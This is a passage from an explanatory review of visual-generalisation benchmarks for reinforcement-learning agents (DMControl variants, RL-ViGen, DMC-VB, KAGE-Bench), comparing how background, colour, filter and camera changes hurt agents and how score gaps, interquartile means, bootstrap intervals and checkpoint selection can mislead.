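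A cleaner test would run one trained TD-MPC2 agent with and without planning on the same clean and changed images. Without planning, the agent's policy network, which normally suggests some of the action sequences the planner considers, would choose actions directly. The encoder and its errors would be identical in both cases. If errors grow during planning, the agent should lose more return with planning than without it when the appearance changes, and the drop should increase with the planning horizon. Park and colleagues don't report this comparison.

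## Benchmarks that change the picture and keep the task

To find out which visual changes make an agent fail, researchers need tests that change how a scene looks but keep the physics, controls and rewards the same. Most of the early tests build on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks such as walking, balancing a pole or catching a ball in a cup. An agent can earn up to 1,000 points per episode. The standard suite has one background, fixed lighting and a constant camera view, so an agent can solve its tasks without learning to ignore changes in appearance.

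The six benchmarks below add visual variety in different ways, and their designs limit what a low score can mean. If a distraction first appears at test time, the score measures how well the agent copes with a change in appearance. If the distraction was also present in training, the agent may have failed to learn the task in the first place. If several things change at once, it is impossible to tell from a low score which change caused it.

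| Benchmark | What changes | Distractions in training? | Can researchers trace a failure to one factor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl Generalization Benchmark (2020) | Colours, or a video background | No | Partly, because the colour tests recolour background, floor and robot together |
| DMC Remastered (2020) | Floor, background, body colour, camera, lighting | No, in the main tests | Yes |
| Distracting Control Suite (2021) | Background, camera, colour | Optional | Yes, when it changes one at a time |
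| RL-ViGen (2023) | Appearance, lighting, camera, scene structure, robot body | No | Sometimes |
| DMC-VB (2024) | Background, camera and robot colour together; textures in mazes | Yes | No |
| KAGE-Bench (2026) | Background, character, distractors, filters, lights, ground colour | Only in a few background pairs | Yes, in nearly every pair |

### New colours, videos and floors

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, in which agents train in one fixed scene and are tested in four kinds of altered scene. Two recolour the background, the floor and the robot, either mildly or strongly. The other two show a natural video, which replaces only the sky in the easy version and everything around the robot, including the floor, in the hard version.

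The hard videos lowered scores by far the most. Hansen and Wang tested CURL, a method that trains the encoder to match different crops of the same image. On the walking task, it averaged 645 points with mild recolouring, 556 with easy videos and 58 with hard ones. They attributed the drop under hard videos to observational overfitting and noticed that such agents tended to rely on features like shadows, which may correlate with reward in training but may be absent in the test.

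However, removing the floor may take away useful information as well as misleading cues, because the floor also shows the robot where the ground is. SODA, Hansen and Wang's method, scored 381 with the hard videos, so the images must still contain enough information to walk much better than CURL did. But SODA scored 768 with the easy videos, and the missing ground could explain some of the difference.

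DMC Remastered avoids part of this problem by changing one thing at a time. Grigsby and Qi (2020), in *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, gave each scene a visual seed, a number that fixes how everything looks. A separate seed fixes the robot's starting position, so the simulator can draw the same movement in millions of ways. Agents trained with the standard look, and Grigsby and Qi then tested them on 100 visual seeds, with three starting positions for each. These are the average scores on the walking task for an agent that had trained on randomly shifted images:

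| What changed in the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 919 |
| Lighting | 830 |
| Body colour | 551 |
| Camera | 518 |
| Background | 106 |
| Floor | 31 |
| Everything | 28 |

A new floor pattern alone did almost as much damage as changing everything. For this type of agent, either the floor or the background was the most harmful change in all six tasks, but the order of the other changes varied. New lighting cut this agent's score from 713 to 322 in the running task, although Grigsby and Qi conclude that all the methods adapted well to it.

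To check whether the new scenes were simply harder to see in, they also trained agents from scratch in three altered versions of the walking task. Most reached about the same score as in the standard scene, apart from some runs that collapsed early in training. The agents trained in the standard scene therefore failed because the new textures were unfamiliar, not because the textures were too confusing to learn from.

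### Distractions during training

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) lets researchers increase each kind of visual change gradually. It has a setting from 0 to 1 for how far the camera may move and another for how far colours may drift from the originals. For backgrounds, researchers choose how many videos to use or how strongly to blend a video with the original sky. The changes can stay fixed for an episode or vary from frame to frame.

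Stone and colleagues trained agents without distractions, then tested them while increasing one type of distraction at a time. The best methods lost half their score when the colour setting reached 0.6 or the camera setting reached 0.2, which lets the viewing angle shift by up to 18 degrees. Blending video into the original sky also halved their score, even when the video made up less than 10% of the blend. The settings have no common unit, so a colour setting of 0.6 isn't necessarily three times as large a change as a camera setting of 0.2.

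In a second set of experiments the distractions were present in training as well, and Stone and colleagues looked at what happens when several occur together. One of their agents used QT-Opt, a form of Q-learning for robots, and trained on slightly shifted images. It kept 84% of its normal score with a moving camera, 93% with changing colours and 83% with video backgrounds. If each distraction took away its share independently, the agent would keep

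$$0.84\times0.93\times0.83\approx0.65$$

of its score with all three. It kept only 0.33. The combined score fell short of the product in all sixteen comparisons, which covered four methods, two difficulty levels, and fixed and moving distractions.

Stone and colleagues conclude that distractions compound one another. The encoder may find the combination especially confusing. Alternatively, its errors may merely add up and still cause a sudden collapse in the score, because a walking robot can recover from a small misjudgement but may fall after several. The experiment measures only returns, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

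To check what a low score means, Stone and colleagues trained some agents with the camera turned backwards, so that they could see nothing relevant to the task. At the medium difficulty level with moving distractions, the ordinary agents, the best of which averaged 103 points, barely did better than these. An agent may therefore be able to score around 100 in these tasks without seeing anything relevant.

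*DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) also puts the distractions in the training data, but its agents learn from recorded play instead of trial and error. The dataset contains a million steps for each combination of task, distraction level and demonstrator skill. The simplest agent learns by behavioural cloning, which means copying the recorded action for each image. The test uses new distractions of the same kind as those in training, so it measures generalisation within the training distribution. Because behavioural cloning doesn't use reward, the results show little about how reward leads agents to rely on scenery, but they do show how hard it is to extract the right information from a cluttered image.

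Ortiz and colleagues recorded the latent states along with the images, which is the benchmark's most useful feature. An agent that learns to copy actions directly from the states isn't affected by visual distractions, so its score shows how much better vision could help. The table gives average scores for agents that copied an expert and for agents that copied a mediocre demonstrator with about half the expert's final reward. Fixed distractions stay the same throughout an episode, while changing ones include a video and a moving camera.

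| Task and demonstrator | From states | Images, no distractions | Fixed distractions | Moving distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 960 | 948 | 932 | 913 |
| Cheetah, expert | 890 | 861 | 493 | 329 |
| Cheetah, mediocre | 460 | 460 | 454 | 417 |
| Humanoid, expert | 780 | 587 | 103 | 82 |
| Humanoid, mediocre | 416 | 406 | 288 | 238 |

With moving distractions, the walker lost little of its score, whereas the running cheetah lost more than half. Vision alone probably doesn't explain the cheetah's loss, because under the same distractions agents that copied a mediocre demonstrator scored 417, while those that copied an expert scored 329. Agents that copied the mediocre demonstrator also scored higher on the walking humanoid, by an even larger margin.

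Ortiz and colleagues suggest that the mediocre recordings cover a wider range of situations. An expert rarely stumbles, so its recordings contain little about how to recover. A small visual error can then take the agent into a position it has never seen, where it makes more mistakes. If so, the drop from 861 to 329 includes the effects of these later mistakes as well as the initial visual errors. The background, camera and robot colour also change together, so the scores don't show which of them caused the visual errors.

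### The risk of tuning methods to one benchmark

By 2023, the DMControl Generalization Benchmark had become a standard way to show that a new method worked. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) warned in *RL-ViGen* that this could encourage methods that overfit to the benchmark itself. A researcher who keeps adjusting a method until it handles video backgrounds behind a walking robot may end up with a method that works only in that setting.

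RL-ViGen covers a wider range of tasks: locomotion, driving, indoor navigation, moving objects with a robot arm and manipulating tools with a robotic hand. Each agent trains in one fixed setting and is then tested with new colours, lighting or camera positions, and in some domains with a new scene structure or a different robot. Yuan and colleagues put eight existing methods into a single code base and ran each with five seeds.

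No method did best in every test. PIE-G, which uses an encoder pretrained on photographs, did best in the indoor tests and with the robotic hand. SRM, which randomly removes some coarse or fine patterns from its training images, did best in the driving tests with rain and darkness. When the camera moved far from its usual position, SGQN was almost the only method that still worked.

SGQN gives the most concrete support for the warning. It estimates which pixels matter for the agent's decisions and trains the agent to rely on those. In practice this tends to separate a robot in the middle of the picture from the background, which suits the locomotion tasks well. SGQN did poorly in first-person driving and indoor navigation, and Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the agent's own body not being in view. The other results could simply mean that different methods suit different kinds of image,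 which is a good reason to test widely but doesn't show that anyone tuned a method too closely to one benchmark.

Broader coverage makes failures harder to interpret. To measure generalisation to new road layouts, Yuan and colleagues trained agents on a highway and tested them on narrow roads, tunnels and roundabouts in heavy rain at sunset. All the methods did badly, but the scores don't separate the effect of the roads from that of the weather. A new robot arm changes how the machine moves as well as how it looks, so that test isn't a pure appearance shift either.

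A good score can be misleading. In the driving tests, DrQ, which trains on slightly altered images, generalised better than expected. Yuan and colleagues suspect that it had learned to take much the same actions whatever the camera showed. An agent that hardly uses the image loses little performance when the image changes.

### How KAGE-Bench separates the factors

KAGE-Bench (ICML 2026) has less variety of tasks but allows much finer control over the picture. It is the platform game in which the skeleton mostly stood still against a purple background. The game has 128 background pictures, 27 animated characters and plain geometric shapes, along with filters and lights that researchers can adjust separately. Cherepanov and colleagues combined these into 34 pairs of game versions, with one version in each pair for training and the other for testing. The physics and rewards are identical within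 a pair, so any difference in score must come from how the agent acts when the picture changes.

The pairs form six groups. Filters alter the finished image, for example by making it brighter, while effects add glowing lights. The layout group recolours the ground. The remaining groups change the background, add irrelevant characters or shapes, or alter the character that the agent controls. According to the paper, each pair changes exactly one setting, although one pair turns a teal circle into a pink line, changing both colour and shape.

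For every pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten of the PPO agents described at the start, using different seeds, for 25 million steps each. At regular intervals they tested each agent for 128 episodes on both versions of the game. The whole benchmark took 340 training runs and about 500 hours on high-end graphics processors. This is practical mainly because the simulator is very fast, and the same experiment would need much more computing time on the older robot simulators.

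Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs based on a pilot, in which they varied one drawing setting after another and watched how the same kind of PPO agent responded. The chosen pairs ranged from harmless to disastrous. They kept some easy pairs on purpose, because an agent that fails those too probably never learned the game.

### Success and distance by visual factor

The next table shows each group's average results. The loss of success is relative, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as a 50% loss. As before, the scores come from the best moments of each run.

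| Group | Pairs | Success in training version | Success in test version | Loss of success | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 9 | 83% | 11% | 86.8% | 11.7% |
| Effects | 3 | 82% | 16% | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Layout colour | 1 | 86% | 32% | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Distractors | 6 | 81% | 56% | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| Agent appearance | 5 | 76% | 60% | 21.1% | 2.4% |

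Filters and lights reduce the agents' success the most, but new backgrounds most reduce the distance they travel. Under a filter, a few hesitations are enough to make an agent fail, while some new backgrounds keep the character from moving forward much at all.

Success in the training version is below 100% mainly because some agents never learned the game. In many pairs the average is 90% with a standard error of 10 points, which is what nine perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. The relative loss largely corrects for this. If eight out of ten agents learn the game and each of those succeeds half as often in the test, the average falls from 80% to 40%. The relative loss is then 50%, the same as for each agent that learned the game.

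### What the filters take away

The group average for filters covers nine changes, most of which nearly eliminated success:

| Filter | What it does to the picture | Success, training to test | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift of 180 degrees | Replaces each colour by its opposite | 86% to 1% | 23.5% |
| Saturation 0 | Removes all colour | 100% to 2% | 12.6% |
| Brightness 1 | Makes everything much lighter | 90% to 4% | 20.3% |
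| Contrast 128 | Pushes nearly every colour value to its minimum or maximum | 94% to 8% | 18.0% |
| Gaussian noise | Adds strong random speckle | 90% to 13% | 6.4% |
| Vignette | Darkens the edges | 80% to 16% | 2.2% |
| Pixelation | Merges pixels into larger blocks | 67% to 44% | 6.6% |

Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, and a shift of 180 degrees moves every colour to the opposite side. Yellow becomes blue and cyan becomes red, while black, white and grey don't change. The outlines of the ground and the character stay the same, so a person could carry on playing. The agents had succeeded in 86% of episodes before the shift, but almost never finished the course after it.

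Such a change can be drastic because the network receives colour as separate red, green and blue channels. Pure cyan has full green and blue values and no red, and pure red has the reverse. The game's ground is cyan by default, so a half-turn of the colour wheel darkens it in the green and blue channels and brightens it in the red one. An encoder that has learned to find the ground through green or blue then gets no signal from it in those channels, much like the maze agents that could no longer find a recoloured line.

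The layout pair is a useful comparison because it recolours only the ground, from cyan to red. Success fell from 86% to 32%, but the distance the character travelled fell by only 4%. If the agents in the hue test also trained on the default ground, the new ground colour can explain only part of their failure. The rest may come from the other colours in the picture or from several changes compounding. It could also come from a difference between the two reds, since the filter calculates its red and the layout pair takes one from a fixed palette.

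Removing colour gives the clearest result in the group. With colour, all ten agents finished every episode, and their average return was −9, close to the best in the benchmark. Without it, they still covered 87% of their usual distance, but they finished only 2% of episodes and their return fell to −603. The agents could evidently make some progress from light and dark alone, but they couldn't time their jumps well enough to complete the course.

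Pixelation did much less harm than any other filter, perhaps because it is mild. It merges blocks of three by three pixels, and the default steps in the ground are 5 to 10 pixels high, so most steps remain visible. A stronger version might have hurt the agents much more. So although pixelation destroys fine detail and roughly preserves the colours, this result is weak evidence that these agents depend on colour more than on detail.

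A filter that randomly shifts the colours at every step reduced success from 80% to 7%, yet the average distance rose by 3.4%. These figures are consistent with eight agents having learned the game and two having failed to. The flickering colours presumably made the eight worse, but may have helped the other two get unstuck, which would be enough to raise the average. Cherepanov and colleagues don't report the runs separately, so this is only a plausible explanation.

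In the effects group, the lights produced results similar to those of the filters. Four glowing lights reduced success from 89% to 4% and distance by about a quarter. With the other two pairs, which changed the light's intensity and how sharply it fades, 22% of episodes succeeded.

### Backgrounds, lookalikes and costumes

The average for backgrounds combines two very different sets of results. In five of the ten pairs, the agents trained against plain black and succeeded in 1% to 7% of test episodes. Random noise impaired movement the most, with the average distance falling from 456 to 124. In the other five pairs, the agents trained against one or more pictures or several plain colours, and success fell by no more than 19% in any pair.

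The average loss of 53.3% is therefore far from the loss in either half of the group. The five black pairs alone would give a loss of about 96%, making backgrounds the most damaging factor, ahead of filters. The other five alone would give a loss of about 7%, the smallest of any factor. Backgrounds are hard to place at a single rank because the harm from a new one depends heavily on what the agent saw in training.

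Cherepanov and colleagues also tested agents trained on a black background on growing sets of background colours, starting with black and adding white, red, green and blue. Average success fell with each addition, but it could fall this way even if the four added colours were equally hard, because the test divides its episodes equally among the colours. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on black and never on any other colour would average 45% with two colours and 30% with three.

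The effect of distractors varied widely between pairs. Other characters standing in the landscape reduced success by at most 1.4%, even when they were skeletons like the one the agent controlled. Skeletons that followed the camera, and so stayed in view near the agent's own, reduced it by 31.4%, while followers drawn from the full set of 27 characters reduced it by 14.4%. In the worst case, seven moving shapes identical to the agent's own teal circle cut success from 75% to 6%.

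These results suggest that the agents locate their character partly by its appearance and can mistake a lookalike for it. But the followers also move and jump, and the tests differ in how many objects they add, so resemblance may not fully explain the results. More direct evidence comes from tests in which the researchers varied only the number of identical shapes. Success declined steadily as that number rose from none to eleven.

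Changing the character itself mattered least. Agents trained with a teal circle lost 14.1% of their success when it turned pink, 30.0% when it became a teal line and 31.3% when it became a pink line. Agents trained with a skeleton lost only 8.3% when it became a clown. The larger losses with lines are only weak evidence that shape matters more than colour, because each figure comes from a separate set of ten agents, and their average success has standard errors of up to 16 percentage points. A line also covers fewer pixels than a circle, so it may simply be harder to see.

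The character's small size could help explain the whole group's low ranking. The standard character fits in a box of 16 by 24 pixels, or 2.3% of the image, whereas a filter affects the whole picture. But the size of the changed area can't be the main explanation overall, because swapping one background picture for another changes most of the screen, and agents trained with a single background picture lost less than 10% of their success when it was replaced.

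### How far the ranking carries over

Comparing each training version with its test version gives strong evidence of what causes a failure, because both have the same physics and reward, the same ten agents play both, and the researchers know exactly what they changed. If agents that always finish the course in colour almost never finish it in grey, the loss of colour is responsible.

Comparisons between the groups are much less secure, because the benchmark has no common measure of how large a change is. Many of the filters are set at or near the limit of their range, which is 180 degrees for a hue shift and zero for saturation. The vignette has a strength of 10, although a comment in the configuration file gives the expected range as roughly 0 to 1. Turning a skeleton into a clown is a modest change by comparison. Filters might rank lower with gentler settings, and layout's third place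 rests on just one pair of colours.

The selection of pairs adds to this problem. Cherepanov and colleagues learned from the pilot which settings would break a PPO agent, and then decided how many severe and mild cases to include in each group, so the averages partly reflect those decisions. The individual failures are still real, but a group's score doesn't estimate the effect of a randomly chosen change of that type.

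Other benchmarks rank some of the factors differently. In the Distracting Control Suite, colour was the least harmful of the three kinds of change when agents met it only in the test. In DMC Remastered, a new body colour lowered the walking agent's score by about 40%, far less than a new floor did. In KAGE-Bench, colour changes are among the most damaging pairs. These results may not conflict. The earlier benchmarks recolour objects by varying amounts and their agents control simulated robots, while a KAGE-Bench filter can change every colour on the screen at once. The results show that "colour" is too broad a category to rank reliably.

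Results for new backgrounds also differ between benchmarks. In DMC Remastered, a new landscape behind the walker reduced the score by almost 90%, even though the agent had trained with a normal background rather than plain black. In KAGE-Bench, agents trained with one background picture coped well with another. KAGE-Bench is a platform game whose background can scroll as the character runs, so a single picture may show the agent many patterns during an episode. The robot tasks in DMC Remastered may offer much less variety. No experiment has tested this explanation by fixing the picture in place.

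KAGE-Bench is also far from the settings where people would want to use visual agents. It has one flat, stylised game, with no changes of perspective and no realistic lighting. RL-ViGen comes closer with its simulated streets and buildings, but several of its tests change too many things at once to identify the cause of a failure. Researchers could sensibly combine the two by finding a failure in a realistic task and then reproducing it in a controlled one, changing one factor at a time.

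Cherepanov and colleagues say that the groups' order of difficulty is specific to this benchmark and this type of agent. Their extra tests support this. A PPO agent trained on altered images did better than the plain agent on seven of the eight hard pairs they tried, but on the layout pair its success fell by 96%, compared with 62.8% for the plain agent.

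## Scores, averages and checkpoints

On average, agents in KAGE-Bench's platform game lost 12% of their distance and 87% of their success when a filter was applied to the picture. How harmful filters seem therefore depends on the measure. How researchers average scores, and when in training they take them, can change a conclusion just as much.

### Gaps, drops and shares retained

Let $S_{\text{train}}$ and $S_{\text{test}}$ be an agent's scores under training and test conditions, on any measure. Papers compare them in three ways:

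$$\text{gap}=S_{\text{train}}-S_{\text{test}},\qquad \text{relative drop}=\frac{S_{\text{train}}-S_{\text{test}}}{S_{\text{train}}},\qquad \text{share retained}=\frac{S_{\text{test}}}{S_{\text{train}}}.$$

The gap and the relative drop can rank two visual changes differently. In KAGE-Bench, a strong contrast filter cut success from 94% to 8%, and a bright light added to the centre of the picture cut it from 60% to 1%. The contrast filter caused the larger gap, at 86 points against 59, but the light caused the larger relative drop, at 98.3% against 91.5%. The relative drop is fairer here because several of the agents tested with the light had probably never learned the game.

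An agent that fails in both settings has a gap of zero, as does a policy that acts at random, and its share retained is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Weak agents can look robust for the same reason, as in some results from Park and colleagues. They compared VIGOR, their method for training world models on altered images, with reduced versions of it on two robot-arm tasks (opening a door and putting a peg in a hole) under three strengths of visual change.

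| Version | Easy | Hard | Extreme | Extreme as a share of easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 332.0 | 236.7 | 146.0 | 44% |
| Only slightly shifted training images | 134.2 | 112.6 | 93.4 | 70% |
| Without the two consistency terms | 74.2 | 83.2 | 80.2 | 108% |

The version in the last row has the best share retained and the lowest score at every strength. It had little to lose.

The table compares extreme scenes with easy ones because Park and colleagues show scores for unchanged scenes only in plots. They report that returns also tend to fall from unchanged to easy scenes, so the full method probably loses more than 56% of its unchanged-scene score under extreme changes. It beat all eight rival methods in the study, but reporting only that would omit this loss.

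Relative drops are also misleading when scores are negative. Under the filters in KAGE-Bench, the average return fell from −204.8 to −652.4, which the formula gives as a drop of −219%. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore report the absolute value of the difference for returns, but this doesn't show whether the return rose or fell. Agents trained with three background pictures did slightly better with a new picture, with a return of −255.0 compared with −277.7 in training, and the results table lists this improvement as a gap of 22.7.

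### Distance, success and return

If the character starts at position $x_0$ and ends at $x_T$, KAGE-Bench defines

$$\text{distance}=x_T-x_0,\qquad \text{progress}=\frac{x_T-x_0}{D},\qquad \text{success}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }x_T-x_0\ge D\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $D=490$. The success rate is the average of the last quantity over episodes. Progress is distance in other units, so the two have the same relative drop and reporting both adds no evidence.

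The success rate depends heavily on the threshold $D$. Agents whose images lost all colour still covered an average distance of 436, but only 2% of their episodes counted as successes. Many more would probably have counted with a threshold of 400. Cherepanov and colleagues write that they did not tune the threshold to exaggerate gaps. A plot of all the distances would let readers apply their own threshold.

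Return has a different weakness because it depends on the size of each reward and penalty in the reward function. The table compares a policy that always presses right and jump with random play and with a policy that presses nothing. Cherepanov and colleagues measured the first two, and the return of the third follows from the reward rules.

| Policy | Success | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always right and jump | 59% | −5,000 |
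| Random keys | 0% | −3,892 |
| No keys | 0% | −2,550 |
| Trained agents, colour removed | 2% | −603 |
| Trained agents, normal colours | 100% | −9 |

Of the three untrained policies, the only one that ever finishes the course has the worst return. Penalties for jumping lower its return by 5,000 points, and its other penalties nearly cancel out the reward for new ground. Random play presses jump about half the time, so it loses about half as many points for jumping.

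The right-and-jump policy ignores the image, so its true gap is zero in every pair of the benchmark. Its 59% success rate is also a useful baseline. In four of the six groups of visual changes, the trained agents' average test success was well below this baseline, and in the other two it was about equal. However, the trained agents wasted far fewer jumps.

### Subtracting random play

Scores from different games have different units. One remedy is to put random play at 0 and a human expert at 1. If $A$ is the agent's average score, $R$ the score of random play and $H$ the expert's, the human-normalised score is

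$$\mathrm{HNS}=\frac{A-R}{|H-R|}.$$

Blüml and colleagues used this for their altered Atari games, with professional game testers as the experts. To measure the effect of an alteration, they also calculated the performance change,

$$\mathrm{PC}=\frac{(M_{\text{mod}}-R_{\text{mod}})-(M_{\text{orig}}-R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}}-R_{\text{orig}}|},$$

where $M$ is the agent's score in the original or modified game and $R$ is the score of random play in the same version. Random play needs its own score in each version because an alteration can make points easier to get. Suppose an agent scores 110 in both versions, while random play scores 10 in the original and 60 in the easier one. The agent's lead over random play has halved, so its performance change is −50%, even though its raw score is the same.

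In a pure appearance shift the two random scores are equal, because random play doesn't depend on the picture. The formula gives a change of −12% under filters when applied to the average returns in KAGE-Bench. This is close to the loss of distance but far from the loss of success. The result also depends on the reference policy, and the same returns give −19% if random play is replaced by a policy that presses nothing.

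The two Atari measures can give different impressions of the same agent. IMPALA lost more than half of its lead over random play on 10 of the 15 games that Blüml and colleagues also tested with human players. Its human-normalised score still averaged above 1 across their larger set of altered games, because it had started so far above the human reference that it remained above it after a large drop.

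### Means and interquartile means

Human-normalised scores can be very large when the expert does little better than random play. If random play scores 10, the expert 15 and the agent 60, the agent's normalised score is 10, and one such game can dominate an average over many. The interquartile mean limits this effect by leaving out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averaging the rest. For the eight scores 0, 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 100 and 400, the ordinary mean is 75 and the interquartile mean is 25.

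Blüml et al. and Park et al. both use this measure and cite Agarwal, Schwarzer et al. (2021), *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. The argument for it is that a few exceptionally good runs can pull the mean far above what an agent typically achieves.

The choice greatly changes VIGOR's results on Robosuite, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The table shows average returns in changed scenes, with 95% intervals in brackets. SRM trains on images with some coarse or fine patterns removed, and Dr. G is an earlier world-model method designed for unfamiliar scenes.

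| Method | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | 131.8 (124.9 to 138.8) | 58.7 (50.8 to 67.2) |
| SRM | 91.8 (87.2 to 96.6) | 50.5 (45.5 to 55.6) |
| Dr. G | 54.0 (52.0 to 56.3) | 3.6 (2.4 to 5.1) |
| DrQ-v2 | 41.0 (39.3 to 42.8) | 15.7 (14.2 to 17.2) |

VIGOR beats SRM by 43.6% on the mean and by 16.2% on the interquartile mean. The lead on the interquartile mean is much less certain, because the difference of 8.2 points has a margin of error of about 9.6 points if the two intervals are independent.

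No single task explains the larger figure, since VIGOR's mean return was between 39% and 56% higher than SRM's on each of the four. The spread of scores within a task is a more likely explanation. In door-opening, VIGOR averaged 143.9 with a standard deviation of 201.6. A return of about 426 in a third of the tests and zero in the others would give almost the same mean and standard deviation. SRM averaged 92.5 with a standard deviation of 90.9, which suggests more even results. VIGOR may therefore open the door very well in a minority of tests, many of which the interquartile mean would leave out.

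Dr. G ranks above DrQ-v2 on the mean but below it on the interquartile mean. It leads on the mean because it scored 200.8 on the peg task, against 128.8 for DrQ-v2. Returns on that task are much higher than on the other three, so the peg scores fall mostly in the top quarter, which the interquartile mean omits. The remaining scores come mainly from the other tasks, including lifting a cube, where DrQ-v2 scored 27.0 and Dr. G 1.3.

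This is a side effect of pooling raw returns. A measure meant to discard exceptional runs instead discards most of a task's runs. Scaling each task's returns to a common range first would reduce this. On the DeepMind Control Suite, where every task has a maximum return of 1,000, VIGOR's lead over SRM is 3.4% by one measure and 2.6% by the other.

Leaving out extreme scores is also the wrong choice for some questions, such as whether a training method is reliable. If nine of ten agents trained with it always finish a course and the tenth never does, the interquartile mean of their success rates is 100%, which hides the tenth agent's failure.

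### What an interval covers

The intervals in the table come from a stratified bootstrap. For each task, this method randomly draws as many scores as the task has, with replacement, so some scores can appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the average, repeats the process many times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. "Stratified" means that the scores are drawn separately within each task, which keeps each task's weight the same.

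The interval's reliability depends on which units are drawn. Scores vary between episodes of one agent, between agents trained with different seeds, between visual settings and between tasks, and more data on one source of variation does little to measure the others. Suppose the ten agents, one of which never finishes the course, are each tested for 128 episodes. Treating all 1,280 episodes as independent gives a success rate of 90% with a standard error of 0.8 points. Treating the ten agents as the units gives a standard error of 10 points. The second figure is the relevant one for predicting the outcome of the next training run, and more episodes wouldn't reduce it.

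VIGOR's Robosuite intervals seem to have a milder form of this problem. Park and colleagues trained ten agents per task and tested them in ten scenes at three strengths, which makes 300 combinations. The widths of the intervals for VIGOR and SRM match what resampling about 300 independent scores per task would give. But 30 scores from one agent are not independent, because a poorly trained agent tends to do badly in all 30 settings. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two scores from the same agent and $V$ the number of settings, the interval should be wider by a factor of roughly

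$$\sqrt{1+(V-1)\rho}.$$

With $V=30$ and $\rho=0.2$ this is 2.6. The margin of error on VIGOR's 40-point lead in the mean then grows from about 8 points to 22, but the lead is still clear. If each agent's scores all rose and fell together, the margin would be 46 points and the lead would be in doubt. The true correlation can't be worked out from the published averages.

Even a correct interval of this kind treats the four tasks as fixed. It estimates results with new seeds on these tasks and can't be used to predict results on a fifth task.

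A plain average over all settings also gives more weight to games with more settings. Blüml and colleagues had up to four variations of some games and one of others, so they averaged the variations within each game first. They also calculated one interquartile mean per participant before averaging over participants, so that someone who played many short episodes counted no more than anyone else.

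### Which checkpoint counts

An agent's weights change throughout training, and researchers save copies of them, called checkpoints, along the way. In KAGE-Bench, Cherepanov and colleagues tested the agents every 300 rounds of PPO, about five times per run, and kept each run's best result separately for each measure and each version of the game.

They use the maximum because performance under a new appearance can rise and then fall during training, and may peak at different times in different runs, so any fixed checkpoint would be arbitrary. The maximum gives what they call an "upper envelope on achievable transfer", which shows whether a method could close the gap at all.

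The objection is that the rule uses the test results to choose the checkpoint. Someone who deploys an agent in an unfamiliar setting has no scores from that setting to choose by. Here is an invented run with five checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in training version | 60% | 85% | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| Success in test version | 40% | 55% | 30% | 20% | 15% |

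KAGE-Bench takes the best value in each row, which gives a gap of $98-55=43$ points. The gap is 82 points at the final checkpoint, 78 at the checkpoint with the best training score, and 30 at the one with the best test score. The 43-point gap combines scores from two different checkpoints, so it doesn't describe any agent that existed during the run.

Chance also raises a maximum. If an agent succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over 128 episodes has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. The best of five independent results would exceed the true rate by about 5 points on average, and the best of fifty by about 10. A method tested more often, or one whose performance swings more during training, therefore gains more from taking the maximum. Comparisons under this rule need the same number of checkpoints for every method.

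Scoring each agent by its best checkpoint favours the agent, so it strengthens evidence of failure but weakens evidence that a new method works. When ten agents average 1% success with every colour reversed, even at their best checkpoints, the failure is clear. Cherepanov and colleagues also plot the learning curves for all 34 pairs, but their tables contain only the maxima, so the tables don't show whether another scoring rule would reorder the groups.

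Using the final checkpoint avoids selection if researchers fix the length of training in advance, but the result then depends on that length. In the icy maze of Suau and colleagues, test scores first rose and then fell, so a longer run would have looked worse. Selecting by training score is also fair, but it can't separate checkpoints that have all mastered the training version, and those may behave quite differently in the test. A better guide would be scores on a third set of appearances, different from both the training and test sets and used only for choosing the checkpoint.

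A method's settings need the same care. VIGOR has a ratio that controls how many training images get only light alterations, and Park and colleagues compared four values of it on the test scenes. On the door and peg tasks, the average return ranged from 179.0 with the worst ratio to 238.3 with the one they adopted. SRM averages 165.8 on those tasks, so VIGOR's lead is 8% with the worst ratio and 44% with the adopted one. Park and colleagues do not say whether they fixed the ratio before seeing these scores. They ran the rival methods with those methods' official settings.

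Researchers can also select the tests. For their comparison with people, Blüml and colleagues picked 15 games and variations on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to do about as well as before. The drops are real, but the share of games with a drop is weak evidence about Atari variations in general. Their choice of agents was less prone to selection bias, because most were finished models from public repositories, which nobody had selected by their scores on the new variations.

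### What a result needs to report

A reader can interpret a score under a changed appearance if the paper gives:

- the scores in both the training and the test version, in the original units;
- a measure of whether the agent completed the task, alongside the return;
- the scores of random play and of a simple policy that ignores the image;
- results for each task and each visual change, before any pooling;
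- the number of separately trained agents, and whether the interval treats agents, episodes or scenes as independent;
- the rule for choosing checkpoints and settings, and whether it used any test scores.

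## Telling a learned shortcut from other causes of failure

An agent's score can fall in a changed game for several reasons. The new version may be harder to play, or its images may be so unfamiliar that the network responds erratically. The agent may also have learned a shortcut that no longer works. The drop looks the same in each case, so to show that a shortcut caused it, researchers need evidence that a particular feature controls the agent's actions and that the agent could have played well without it.

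### What a saliency map measures

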